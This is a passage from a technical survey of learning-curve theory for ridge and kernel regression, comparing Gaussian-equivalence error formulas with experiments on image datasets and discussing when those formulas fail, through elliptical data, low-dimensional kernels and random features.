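Across five datasets and many values of n and the ridge, over 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. The estimates were nearly perfect for large ridges and somewhat less accurate for small ones. At a fixed ridge, they tended to improve as n grew, as expected if the formulas become exact in the limit.

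Wei and colleagues also tested two rival predictors. The norm-based predictor is the norm of the fitted weights divided by √n. The spectrum-only predictor uses the eigenvalues but treats the target as random, with no preferred direction. It has two free parameters, signal strength and noise level, which they fitted to the measured test errors. Generalized cross-validation has no such parameters and used only the training set.

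The table gives each predictor's correlation with the measured test error. It also gives the exponent a from fitting n^(−a) to the error at the best ridge for each n. A negative value of a means the predictor rises with n.

| Dataset and network | Correlation: cross-validation | Correlation: spectrum only | Correlation: norm | Measured exponent | Exponent: cross-validation | Exponent: spectrum only | Exponent: norm |
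|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 18 layers, untrained | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 | 0.166 | 0.192 | 0.008 | −0.121 |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 | 0.162 | 0.182 | 0.134 | −0.044 |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers, pretrained | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.070 | −0.166 |
| Flowers-102, 50 layers, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 | – | – | – | – |
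| Food-101, 101 layers, pretrained | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.035 | −0.188 |

Flowers-102 has only 2,040 images, too few to fit an exponent. The norm-based predictor has the wrong sign everywhere. The spectrum-only predictor does well on CIFAR-10 but is useless on Fashion-MNIST, even though its parameters came from the errors it was supposed to predict. It is missing the target coefficients.

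Pretraining shows how much those coefficients matter. Wei and colleagues found that, surprisingly, it spreads the variance of the features across more directions. On CIFAR-10, the eigenvalues fall roughly as i^(−1.54) for the untrained 18-layer network and as i^(−1.27) for the pretrained one. This slower decay alone should make the pretrained network learn more slowly, but its leading directions contain much more of the target. With both effects included, the theory predicts error exponents of 0.066 without pretraining and 0.181 with it. The measured exponents are 0.059 and 0.162.

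Simon and colleagues cite the results of Wei and colleagues as a reason not to run larger tests themselves, since they expect the two sets of equations to succeed or fail together. But generalized cross-validation could work on data for which the omniscient formula fails. The exponents for pretrained and untrained networks are better evidence for the formula itself, because they depend on how the formula combines eigenvalues and target coefficients. However, the exponents test only the slope of the curve.

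Apart from Higgs, all the datasets in these comparisons consist of images, and none consists of text.

### The exponents for MNIST and CIFAR-10

In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) measured how fast the error of kernel regression falls on real images. They divided MNIST into odd and even digits and CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes, and averaged each curve over 400 runs. At large n, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.4) on MNIST and n^(−0.1) on CIFAR-10. The exponents were essentially the same for a Gaussian kernel and a Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ). Replacing the regression with a support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier, also gave essentially the same exponents.

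Classical guarantees were far from these values. If one assumes only that the target function doesn't change too abruptly, the best guaranteed exponent is 1/d for inputs of dimension d, which is 1/784 for MNIST and 1/3,072 for CIFAR-10. If one instead assumes that the target belongs to the kernel's space of smooth functions, the guaranteed exponent is ½, which is larger than either measured exponent.

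To explain the intermediate values, Spigler and colleagues study what they call Gaussian data, where "Gaussian" describes the target function, not the inputs. The target is a Gaussian random field, a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian, with covariance given by a second kernel. The inputs lie on a regular lattice in their theorem and are spread evenly over a sphere in their simulations. The theorem is therefore not a case of Gaussian universality, and accurate predictions on real images would not show that images can be treated as Gaussian vectors.

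The theorem gives the exponent

β = min(α_T − d, 2α_S)/d,

where α_T and α_S describe how quickly the Fourier transforms of the target's kernel and the regression kernel decay at high frequencies. If the regression kernel isn't the limiting factor, βd/2 is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the target. For MNIST with d = 784 and β = 0.4, that would be about 157 times, which is hard to believe of a function that separates odd from even digits. Spigler and colleagues argue that d should instead measure how quickly the gaps between neighbouring images close as the dataset grows. In d dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as n^(−1/d), and fitting this to the images gives about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. With d = 15 the target needs only about three derivatives. (These dimensions are unrelated to the effective dimension, which depends only on variances.)

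For real images, Spigler and colleagues use a more general rule that the theorem suggests: from n training examples, the model learns roughly the first n eigenfunctions, and the error is proportional to the target variance in the rest. Using the equations of Bordelon and colleagues, they confirm that the error formulas imply the same rule when eigenvalues and coefficients follow power laws and the coefficients don't fall too quickly. They measured the coefficients on a large sample of images and predicted exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10.

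Over a tenfold increase in n, exponents of 0.1 and 0.07 give errors that differ by only about 7%, but the difference grows with extrapolation. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data with an exponent of 0.1 and about 20,000 times as much with 0.07. The comparison also treats the curve's overall height as a free parameter, so it is stronger evidence for the theory's account of which directions remain unlearned than for the full error formula.

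### Whether the inputs already contain the answer

In most of these tests, researchers compute the target coefficients from the labels of the entire pool, including labels the fitted model never had and often those used to measure its error. One could object that a theory given all the labels is bound to predict the learning curve correctly.

The formulas use only the pool's eigenvalues, coefficients and noise variance, but other data that share all of these can have a different learning curve. The vectors in Saeed and Montanari's counterexample, each with a single nonzero coordinate, show this for ridge regression too. Their covariance is the identity matrix, so all p eigenvalues equal 1. Suppose the target is linear with variance 1 and there is no noise or ridge penalty. Each weight stays at zero until a training example has its nonzero entry in that position, and then the model learns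 the weight exactly. After n examples, a fraction of about e^(−n/p) of the positions have not come up, so the test error is about e^(−n/p).

Given the same eigenvalues and coefficients, the Gaussian formulas predict an error of 1 − n/p. At n = p/2 the true error is 0.61 and the prediction is 0.50. At n = p they are 0.37 and zero. The theory is wrong in this example even with complete knowledge of the population's covariance and labelling rule. Real images could have behaved like this, but the experiments show that for squared error they mostly don't.

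The theory must also predict the error at every n and every ridge from a single set of eigenvalues and coefficients. The spectrum-only predictor failed even with two adjustable parameters. In the experiments of Simon and colleagues, the test images weren't in the pool, and generalized cross-validation uses only the training labels.

The objection does limit the theory's practical use. Anyone who can compute the coefficients accurately already has far more labelled examples than the n for which they want a prediction, and could train on them instead. Diagonalizing the kernel matrix for the whole pool of images also takes about as long as fitting the model to that pool once. These tests therefore show that the covariance and target coefficients are enough to explain the curve, but they don't provide a way to forecast it with less data or computation. Karkada and colleagues get closer to a forecast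 by deriving the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions from the pixel covariance, without diagonalizing a kernel matrix.

### Pools that are too small

The formulas describe a population, and a pool of M images stands in for it. The substitution works well while n is much smaller than M and fails as n approaches M. To see why, take an extreme case and suppose the kernel treats every image as unrelated to every other, so the kernel matrix is the identity, and the labels are +1 or −1. Without a ridge, the model memorizes its training labels and predicts zero for any other image, so its error on new images is always 1.

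Diagonalizing the kernel matrix of the pool gives M eigenvalues, all equal to 1/M. The M labels are an exact combination of the M eigenvectors, so in the calculation the target has variance 1 and no noise. Every Lᵢ is then n/M, and the predicted test error is 1 − n/M, which falls linearly to zero as n approaches M, as though the model were learning the task.

The prediction isn't wrong as an average over the pool, because n of the M images are training examples on which the model makes no error. It just isn't the error on new images. Simon and colleagues correct for this with the identity

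M · (pool error) = n · (training error) + (M − n) · (error on the other images),

which they solve for the last term. In the extreme case, this turns 1 − n/M back into 1. More generally, without a ridge the correction multiplies the prediction by M/(M − n). With a pool of 10,000 images, the uncorrected prediction is 10% too low at n = 1,000 and only half the right value at n = 5,000.

Bordelon et al. and Canatar et al. instead measure the error over the same pool of M images, including the n training images, so the measured curve falls along with the predicted one. This makes the comparison consistent, but the curve no longer shows the error on new images once n is a sizeable fraction of M. For example, with 4,000 training examples from a pool of 8,000 digits and no ridge, the error on the training images is zero, so the plotted error is half the error on the other 4,000.

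A finite pool also distorts the eigenvalues. A kernel can have infinitely many, but M images give at most M. Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues measured on a sample approach the true ones slowly, and that a power law fitted to the sample eigenvalues can be misleading. These errors do little harm while n is much smaller than M, because directions with eigenvalues far below κ affect the prediction only through the sums of their λᵢ and vᵢ², which are accurate even if the individual values are wrong. As n approaches M, κ falls to the level of the smallest measured eigenvalues, and their individual errors start to matter.

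Loureiro and colleagues saw the real learning curves deviate from the theory as n approached the size of the full dataset. They explain that in the Gaussian model, enough training data can let the fitted model recover the labelling rule exactly and bring the test error to zero, whereas on real images the error stays above zero however much data is added. A milder bias arises when there are fewer features than images, because the best linear predictor on the full dataset fits some of the noise in that dataset. The measured noise variance is then too low by a fraction of about p/M, the ratio of features to images, which is less than 3% for 1,953 features and 70,000 images.

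Larger pools would solve these problems for kernels, but the time to diagonalize a kernel matrix grows as the cube of the pool size M, so doubling the pool takes eight times as long. With a pool of 10,000 images, an uncorrected prediction is accurate to within a few per cent only up to a few hundred training examples.

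## Ridge regression: when the covariance is enough

Simon and colleagues derived the error formulas by replacing the features with independent Gaussian variables, although real features depend on one another. For ridge regression, the formulas also follow from a much weaker assumption about one number per training example. Many kinds of non-Gaussian data satisfy this assumption.

### How the training data enter the error

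Let X be the n × p matrix whose rows are the training examples, and suppose for now that each label is β·xᵢ plus independent noise of variance σ². The ridge solution is (XᵀX + δI)⁻¹Xᵀy. Write Σ̂ = XᵀX/n for the sample covariance and

R = (Σ̂ + (δ/n)I)⁻¹.

Averaged over the label noise, the test error is then exactly

σ² + (δ/n)² βᵀRΣRβ + (σ²/n) Tr(ΣRΣ̂R).

The middle term comes from the part of the target that the model misses, and the last term comes from fitting the noise. Since Σ̂ = R⁻¹ − (δ/n)I, the training inputs affect the error only through the resolvent R. Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, start from the same two terms.

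To find the typical value of R, multiply it by its own inverse:

(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀR + (δ/n)R = I.

If xᵢ and R were independent, we could average them separately and put Σ in place of xᵢxᵢᵀ. They aren't, because R contains xᵢ. So let R₋ᵢ be the same matrix computed without example i. A standard identity for matrix inverses gives, for any data,

xᵢᵀR = xᵢᵀR₋ᵢ / (1 + qᵢ), where qᵢ = xᵢᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ / n.

Now xᵢ and R₋ᵢ are independent, and the only obstacle left is the random number qᵢ in the denominator. Suppose that all the qᵢ are close to a common value q. Leaving out one example hardly changes R, so its average R̄ satisfies

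ΣR̄/(1 + q) + (δ/n)R̄ = I.

With κ = (δ/n)(1 + q), the solution is

(δ/n)R̄ = κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹.

The right side is a deterministic equivalent of (δ/n)R. Individual entries of R still fluctuate, but the sums that enter the error hardly do. The common value q must equal Tr(ΣR̄)/n, so Σᵢ Lᵢ = nq/(1 + q). Since δ/κ = n/(1 + q), adding the two gives Σᵢ Lᵢ + δ/κ = n, which is the Gaussian theory's equation for κ.

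The error contains R twice, and the average of RΣR is larger than R̄ΣR̄. To find this average, one can add a small multiple tΣ inside the inverse, repeat the calculation and differentiate at t = 0. The result is E₀R̄ΣR̄, with the same overfitting coefficient E₀ as before. The middle term of the error becomes E₀ Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² and the last becomes (E₀ − 1)σ², so the total is the Gaussian formula, which depends on the features only through their covariance.

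### The condition on the data

Since R₋ᵢ is independent of xᵢ, we can think of it as a fixed matrix A. The average of xᵀAx is Tr(ΣA) for any distribution with covariance Σ and mean zero. The derivation needs more than this: for a typical example, xᵀAx has to be close to that average. In the proportional regime, the simplest form of the condition is that

(xᵀAx − Tr(ΣA)) / n → 0 in probability

for every sequence of fixed matrices A with bounded norm. Cheng and Montanari use a version for finite n, the Hanson–Wright inequality. It requires constants c and C such that, for every A and every t > 0,

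P( |xᵀAx − Tr(ΣA)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −c · min( t²/(C⁴‖B‖²_F), t/(C²‖B‖) ) ),

where B = Σ^(1/2) A Σ^(1/2), ‖B‖²_F is the sum of its squared entries and ‖B‖ is its largest singular value.

For Gaussian x and symmetric A, the standard deviation of xᵀAx is √2 ‖B‖_F. When A is R₋ᵢ, the eigenvalues of B are roughly proportional to the learnabilities Lᵢ, so the standard deviation of qᵢ is about √(2Σᵢ Lᵢ²)/Σᵢ Lᵢ times its mean. This ratio is at most √(2/Σᵢ Lᵢ), because no Lᵢ exceeds 1. Without a ridge, and with fewer examples than features, the Lᵢ add up to n and the bound is √(2/n), or 14% for n = 100. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features or the effective dimension. The squared length of a Gaussian vector with an effective dimension of 9, the value for CIFAR-5m, has a standard deviation of 47% of its mean, but qᵢ varies much less because R₋ᵢ shrinks the strong directions.

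In the classical case, x = Σ^(1/2) z, where the entries of z are independent with variance 1 and fourth moment m. The variance of xᵀAx is then at most max(2, m − 1) ‖B‖²_F, where B = Σ^(1/2) A Σ^(1/2). To get the exponentially small probabilities in the Hanson–Wright inequality, Cheng and Montanari require the entries of z to have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones, up to a constant.

The coordinates of z may also depend on each other. Cheng and Montanari allow this if every convex function of z that changes no faster than the distance moved stays close to its mean. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, use a related condition, which covers smooth functions of Gaussian noise. Let x = Φ(z), where z is standard Gaussian and Φ never stretches distances by more than a fixed factor. Then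 there is a constant C, independent of the dimension, such that every smooth function φ satisfies

Var φ(x) ≤ C · E‖∇φ(x)‖².

The gradient of xᵀAx is 2Ax, so the variance of xᵀAx is at most 4C·Tr(A²Σ). If the eigenvalues of A and Σ are bounded, this bound grows only in proportion to p, and the condition requires only that the variance be much smaller than n². Image generators can be functions of this kind, but that alone doesn't establish whether photographs meet the condition.

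This doesn't require the model's output w·x to be Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues fitted 50 examples with 30 independent features, each with a two-peaked distribution. The outputs clearly weren't Gaussian, yet the test error matched the error on the Gaussian surrogate. The match disappeared once they mixed some absolute error into the squared loss.

The sparse vectors of Saeed and Montanari, which have a single nonzero coordinate of ±√p, all have the same length but fail the condition. If k other training examples have their nonzero coordinate in the same position as example i, then qᵢ = p/(kp + δ). This is p/δ when k = 0 and about 1/k otherwise, so with a small ridge, qᵢ is very large for some examples and at most about 1 for others.

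El Karoui (2009), in *Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices*, advises anyone applying random matrix results to plot histograms of the lengths of the data vectors and of the angles between them. In the standard models, all lengths are nearly equal and all pairs of vectors are nearly orthogonal. However, the lengths test the condition only for A = I. The Gaussian with effective dimension 9 would fail this check even though the formulas hold for it, and the sparse vectors would pass even though the formulas fail for them. Checking the qᵢ themselves is more direct. They can be computed from a single fit, because 1 − Hᵢᵢ = 1/(1 + qᵢ), where H is the matrix that turns training labels into fitted values.

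With real labels, the part u of a label that β·x leaves unexplained is usually a function of the image, not independent noise. For n much larger than p and no ridge, the standard large-sample formula for the test error added by fitting u is E[u² · xᵀΣ⁻¹x]/n. If xᵀΣ⁻¹x is close to its mean p for nearly every example, as the condition on quadratic forms requires, and u has no extreme values, this is about p·E[u²]/n, the same as if u were independent noise.

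### From Marchenko and Pastur to finite samples

Marchenko and Pastur studied independent features. With p features of variance 1 and n examples, where p ≤ n, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread over the interval from (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))². With 200 features and 400 examples, they range from about 0.09 to 2.9, although every eigenvalue of the true covariance is 1. In the 1990s, Jack Silverstein and Zhidong Bai extended the result to general covariances, but they still assumed that the features were linear transformations of independent entries.

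El Karoui showed that the proofs depend on the concentration of quadratic forms, not on independence. This extended the results to data such as the Gaussian copula, in which each coordinate of a correlated Gaussian vector passes through its own nonlinear function. *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results* (El Karoui and Kösters, 2011) then treated the inverse matrices that occur in ridge regression. It requires only mild conditions on the moments of linear and quadratic forms, which log-normal data satisfy. In 2018, Cosme Louart and Romain Couillet proved deterministic equivalents using Hanson–Wright-type inequalities.

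Much of this theory assumes that n and p grow in proportion. Cheng and Montanari ask whether a statistician with 1,000 examples and 50 features should treat 50 as a fixed number, a fixed fraction of n, or something like n^(2/3). They avoid the question by fixing the distribution of the features, which may be infinitely many, and bounding the approximation error at each n. Their bounds are also relative, so they scale with the quantity being predicted. An additive error of 0.01 would make a prediction useless once the excess error is 0.001. If the eigenvalues follow a power law and δ/(nκ) is not close to 0 or 1, the relative error is roughly 1/n for the noise term and 1/√n for the term from the part of the target that the regression misses.

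The theorem has an intuitive form, which Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, sets out. Imagine that instead of a training set, one receives a single noisy reading of each target coefficient, vᵢ + ωgᵢ/√n, where the gᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Multiplying each reading by Lᵢ gives an estimate of vᵢ. If ω² equals the test error itself, the squared errors of these estimates plus σ² add up to

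Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + ω² Σᵢ Lᵢ²/n + σ² = ω²,

which is the feedback equation behind E₀. For data that satisfy the theorem's conditions, ridge regression on n complicated vectors has nearly the same error as this much simpler problem.

One of those conditions restricts the target by requiring the sum of vᵢ²/λᵢ² to be finite. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−α) and the vᵢ² as i^(−1−b), the sum is finite only if b > 2α. Since α > 1, b must be larger than 2. But Spigler and colleagues measured error exponents of 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which correspond to values of b far below 2. Even if images satisfied the Hanson–Wright inequality, this theorem would not apply to such tasks. Cheng and Montanari believe that the restriction comes from their method of proof.

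### Theorems for kernels

The features of a kernel are all functions of the same d input numbers, so their quadratic forms fluctuate more than those of independent coordinates. For example, the features of the kernel (u·u′)² are products of pairs of inputs. If u has 100 independent standard normal coordinates, there are 5,050 distinct products, and the squared length of the feature vector is ‖u‖⁴, which varies by about 28%. The squared length of a vector with 5,050 independent Gaussian coordinates varies by only 2%. Products of higher order have even heavier tails, and a kernel such as the Gaussian one contains products of every order.

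Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, therefore treat the first m eigendirections separately from the rest, where m can depend on n. In the first m directions, weighted sums of the features must have light tails, and quadratic forms must satisfy a weaker inequality that allows fluctuations to be larger by a factor φ. φ can grow with the dimension but must stay well below √n.

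The remaining directions don't have to satisfy any such inequality. Instead, their contribution to the kernel matrix must be close to a multiple of the identity. It then has the same effect as a larger ridge, δ plus the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. For this to be possible, the ratio

r = (δ + Σ_{j>m} λⱼ) / λ_{m+1}

must be much larger than n, which means that no single remaining direction matters much. The part of the target that lies in these directions must also have light tails, and then it acts like label noise.

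Under these conditions, Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that the relative error of the Gaussian formula is, with high probability, at most of order

φ/√n + √(n/r),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that grows when the enlarged ridge is small. The theorem allows any target with finite variance that meets the tail condition, so the restriction b > 2α is gone. They also prove, under the same conditions on the features, that generalized cross-validation is accurate for all ridges in a range that includes zero.

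They verify the conditions for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions and kernels that depend only on the inner product. The first m directions are then the polynomials up to some degree ℓ, with φ of order d^((ℓ−1)/2). If ℓ is the whole number closest to log n/log d, the relative error is at most of order

√(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1)),

which is never worse than about d^(−1/4). For d = 24, d^(−1/4) is 0.45 even before constants and logarithms, so the theorem guarantees little at that size. In simulations with d = 24, three kernels and no ridge, however, the formula matched the measured errors closely from n = 2 to n = 20,000, through several peaks.

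Misiakiewicz and Saeed found similarly good agreement on MNIST digits, again without a ridge and for n up to 20,000. But they don't verify their conditions, which they call "hard-to-verify", for the digits. The conditions matter because one can easily construct kernels whose test error remains random at every n. Recent applications of the theory still use artificial inputs. In *Learning between the peaks*, for example, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) derive learning curves for polynomial kernels on Gaussian inputs whose variances follow a power law. No theorem yet covers the match between formula and experiment on real images.

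### Vectors of unequal length

Randomly rescaling Gaussian data is enough to break the condition. Let x = r·g, where g is a standard Gaussian vector and r² is either 0.2 or 1.8, with equal probability and independently of g. The mean of r² is 1, so x has the same covariance as g. But xᵀAx is close to either 0.2 Tr(A) or 1.8 Tr(A), rather than Tr(A). Low-contrast and high-contrast photographs would differ in scale in this way.

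Consider again the example with 200 directions of eigenvalue 1, target variance 1, noise variance 0.1, n = 100 and no ridge. The Gaussian formula gives a test error of 0.70. To find the error for x = r·g, note that the fitted model is the shortest w that satisfies, for every training example,

rᵢ gᵢ·w = rᵢ gᵢ·β + εᵢ.

Dividing by rᵢ gives

gᵢ·w = gᵢ·β + εᵢ/rᵢ.

This is the Gaussian problem with noise εᵢ/rᵢ in place of εᵢ. Without noise, rᵢ drops out completely, so the model misses the same part of the target as before, 1 − 100/200 = 0.5. The noise variance, however, grows by the factor

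E[1/r²] = ½ (1/0.2 + 1/1.8) ≈ 2.78.

In the Gaussian problem, fitting the noise adds σ²n/(p − n) = 0.1 to the test error. Here it adds 0.278. The other terms stay the same because new examples have r² equal to 1 on average, so the test error is 0.5 + 0.278 + 0.1, or about 0.88. The increase comes from the short vectors, which contain a weak signal and the full amount of noise, but which a model without a ridge still has to fit exactly.

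Statisticians call such data elliptical, and El Karoui considers them because they may describe stock prices better than Gaussian data do. The leave-one-out argument still works for them, since qᵢ is close to rᵢ²q for a common q. The same algebra then leads to

Σᵢ Lᵢ = n E[ r²q/(1 + r²q) ] and κ = (δ/n) / E[ r²/(1 + r²q) ].

If r is always 1, these reduce to the equation for κ. Otherwise κ depends on the whole distribution of r. El Karoui derived the corresponding equations for the eigenvalues of the sample covariance and concluded that the Marchenko–Pastur equation isn't robust to this kind of departure from the standard model. The table shows the results of applying the new equations to the example.

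| n | Ridge δ | Gaussian features | Features r·g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The ridge reduces the discrepancy from 25% to 8%, because the model no longer has to fit the short, noisy examples exactly. More data doesn't remove the discrepancy. With more examples than features and no ridge, the noise term multiplies σ² by a factor q, which solves E[r²q/(1 + r²q)] = p/n. Because the expression inside the average is concave in r², any variation in r makes q larger. At n = 400, this variation raises q from 1 to 1.67.

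Generalized cross-validation fails here too. At n = 100 without a ridge, it estimates the error at about 0.44 on average, half the true value, because it uses the mean of quantities that differ greatly between short and long vectors. Leaving out each example in turn and computing its error exactly still gives about 0.88. Comparing the two estimates tests for this kind of failure and takes little compute.

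Heavy tails can make the effect larger. A multivariate Student distribution with ν degrees of freedom, rescaled to have identity covariance, also has the form r·g, with E[1/r²] = ν/(ν − 2). The noise term doubles for ν = 4, triples for ν = 3 and grows without bound as ν approaches 2, where the variance becomes infinite. Urte Adomaityte and colleagues extended exact error predictions to heavy-tailed features in 2024. These predictions depend on the distribution of the lengths as well as the covariance.

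### Kernels in low dimension

In low dimension, the quadratic form can fail to concentrate even for ordinary, evenly spread inputs. For a kernel, one can write it as

δqᵢ = K(xᵢ, xᵢ) − k(xᵢ)ᵀ(K₋ᵢ + δI)⁻¹k(xᵢ),

where K₋ᵢ is the kernel matrix of the other examples and k(xᵢ) contains their kernel values with xᵢ. Take inputs on a line, the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|/s) and no ridge. The expression then depends only on the distances a and b to the nearest neighbours on either side, and for small distances it is about 2ab/(s(a + b)). The gaps between random points vary by about as much as their average, however many points there are. So the qᵢ never settle around a common value as n grows.

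Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, worked out a case where this changes the learning curve's exponent. The target is the sign of x, and the density of the inputs vanishes at the class boundary as |x|^χ, which models data with few ambiguous examples. With a wide Laplace kernel and no ridge, the fitted function is nearly a straight line between neighbouring training points, so it is correct almost everywhere except between the two training points on either side of zero. A new example lands in that gap with probability of order 1/n, so the error falls as n^(−1) for every χ.

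The Gaussian formula gives n^(−1−χ/(χ+2)) instead. For χ = 1 this is n^(−4/3), and the prediction is too low by a factor that grows as n^(1/3). Two training points determine most of the true error, so it remains random at every n. Tomasini and colleagues attribute the failure to this randomness near the class boundary, because the formula assumes that the fitted function hardly varies between training sets. They also note that the eigenfunctions are far from independent Gaussian variables. Near zero they are all large at once, growing as |x|^(−χ/4), much like the features of a long vector in the elliptical example. For χ = 0 the exponent is correct, but the predicted and measured errors still differ when the ridge is small.

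The formula holds again when the ridge δ is large enough. The ridge smooths the fitted function over a width of order (δ/n)^(1/(2+χ)), and if many training points lie within that width, their individual positions no longer matter. Tomasini and colleagues compare this width with the gap at zero and find that the formula holds when δ is well above n^(−1/(1+χ)) and fails when δ is well below it. Their simulations confirm the transition, and the kernel alignment risk estimator breaks down at the same ridge.

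Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression*, reach a similar conclusion for a broad class of kernels. They keep the input dimension fixed, let n grow and compare bounds on how fast the error falls. They call a ridge strong if δ/n is at least of the order of the n-th eigenvalue. Under a strong ridge, the upper bounds are the same for kernel features as for independent ones. In a test with 2,000 features, the error fell at the same rate whether the features were sine functions on an interval, Gaussian variables or coin flips.

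Under a weak ridge, the noise term's growth rate can differ between kernels and independent features. With independent features whose eigenvalues follow a power law, the noise term levels off as n grows. For kernels, Cheng and colleagues prove only that it grows no faster than n^(2(α−1)), up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations on a disk, it stayed bounded for the Laplace kernel but kept growing for the neural tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer. For that neural tangent kernel, the Gaussian theory wrongly predicts that the noise term levels off.

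Cheng and colleagues' results rule out a guarantee for all kernels at a small ridge in a fixed dimension. They conclude that earlier analyses based on Gaussian features apply only when the ridge is strong. This is too broad, because Misiakiewicz and Saeed's theorem for the sphere includes a ridge of zero when the dimension grows with n. Equal rates under a strong ridge also do not establish that the constant factors match, so they are weaker than the agreement seen in experiments on images.

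The failure that Tomasini and colleagues found shrinks quickly as the dimension d increases. They used a scaling argument, which they checked in simulations for d = 2, to show that the true error without a ridge falls as n^(−β) with β = (1 + χ)/(d + χ), while the Gaussian formula predicts β = (1 + 1/d)(1 + χ)/(1 + d + χ). For χ = 1, the exponents are as follows.

| Dimension d | True exponent | Gaussian prediction |
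|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.183 |

Tomasini and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of classes and measured the test error over a wide range of ridges. Their model fitted the results well with χ = 1.5 and d = 35, the dimension that Spigler and colleagues had estimated from distances between images. For these values, the true and predicted exponents are both about 0.07 and differ by 0.1%. With a small ridge, models trained on different samples still disagreed about images close to the class boundary, and a hundredfold increase in n only halved the measure of disagreement. So the average error can follow the Gaussian exponent on real images even where individual predictions still vary with the training sample.

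## Random nonlinear features and their Gaussian equivalents

Photographs may or may not meet the conditions of these theorems, but mathematicians have complete proofs of Gaussian equivalence for the features of an untrained neural network with Gaussian inputs. In that case, the covariance of the Gaussian surrogate can also be calculated from a formula instead of measured.

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the random features model in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernel methods. An input x with d coordinates passes through p neurons with random weights, which gives the features

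z = σ(Wx).

The rows wⱼ of W are independent random unit vectors. The activation σ(·), which is unrelated to the noise variance σ², is a nonlinear function that acts on each of the p numbers wⱼ·x separately. W stays fixed, and training only fits a linear model to the p features, so the model is a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer is trained. For now, we assume that the coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables.

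### From the activation to linear plus noise

Each wⱼ·x is then a standard normal variable, and the natural way to expand σ is in Hermite polynomials, which are the polynomials that are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. The first four, scaled to have mean square one, are

He₀(u) = 1, He₁(u) = u, He₂(u) = (u² − 1)/√2, He₃(u) = (u³ − 3u)/√6.

Any activation whose output has finite variance can be written as σ(u) = Σₖ μₖ Heₖ(u), with μₖ = E[σ(G) Heₖ(G)] for a standard normal G.

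These polynomials have a second useful property. If two standard normal variables have correlation ρ, then their k-th Hermite polynomials have correlation ρᵏ, and polynomials of different degree are uncorrelated. The correlation between wⱼ·x and wₗ·x is wⱼ·wₗ, so

E[σ(wⱼ·x) σ(wₗ·x)] = Σₖ μₖ² (wⱼ·wₗ)ᵏ.

This formula is exact. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and wⱼ·wₗ is typically about 1/√d in magnitude. For d = 200, that is 0.07, its square is 0.005 and its cube is 0.00035.

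Small correlations can still matter if there are many neurons. With p = 600, the squared correlations between the linear part of one neuron and the linear parts of all the others add up to about p/d = 3. For the quadratic parts the sum is about 3p/d², or 0.045. In the proportional regime, the first sum stays at 3 as d grows and the second goes to zero. The quadratic parts of different neurons therefore become effectively uncorrelated, and the cubic and higher parts do so even faster. Counting dimensions leads to the same conclusion. Quadratic functions of 200 variables form a space of 20,100 dimensions, and the quadratic parts of 600 neurons are 600 nearly perpendicular vectors in it. (All the squares (wⱼ·wₗ)² are positive, which leaves a weak component common to all neurons. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, absorb it into the constant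 term.)

So each neuron has a private remainder that is almost uncorrelated with the other neurons' remainders and exactly uncorrelated with every linear function of x. The remainder is still a deterministic function of x, but in a weighted sum over many neurons the remainders behave like independent Gaussian noise. This gives the replacement

zⱼ → μ₀ + μ₁ wⱼ·x + μ* gⱼ,

where the gⱼ are independent standard normal variables and μ*² = E[σ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁² is the total variance of all terms of degree two and higher.

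For the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(u) = max(0, u), the mean is μ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The linear coefficient is E[G·max(0, G)] = ½, because the positive half of the distribution contributes half of E[G²]. The mean square is also ½, so μ* = √(½ − 1/(2π) − ¼) ≈ 0.301. The table compares these values with those of two other activations.

| Activation | μ₀ | μ₁ | μ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, u) | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.301 |
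| sign(u) | 0 | 0.798 | 0.603 |
| \|u\| | 0.798 | 0 | 0.603 |

The absolute value has no linear part, so in the proportional regime its features are a constant plus noise, and regression on them learns nothing.

### Only the linear part of the target

Hong Hu and Yue Lu proved in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* that the replacement preserves both the training error and the test error. In their theorem the label is a function g(s) of a single projection s = u·x, where u has length one. The loss must be convex and smooth, and the penalty on the weights strongly convex. The limiting test error is

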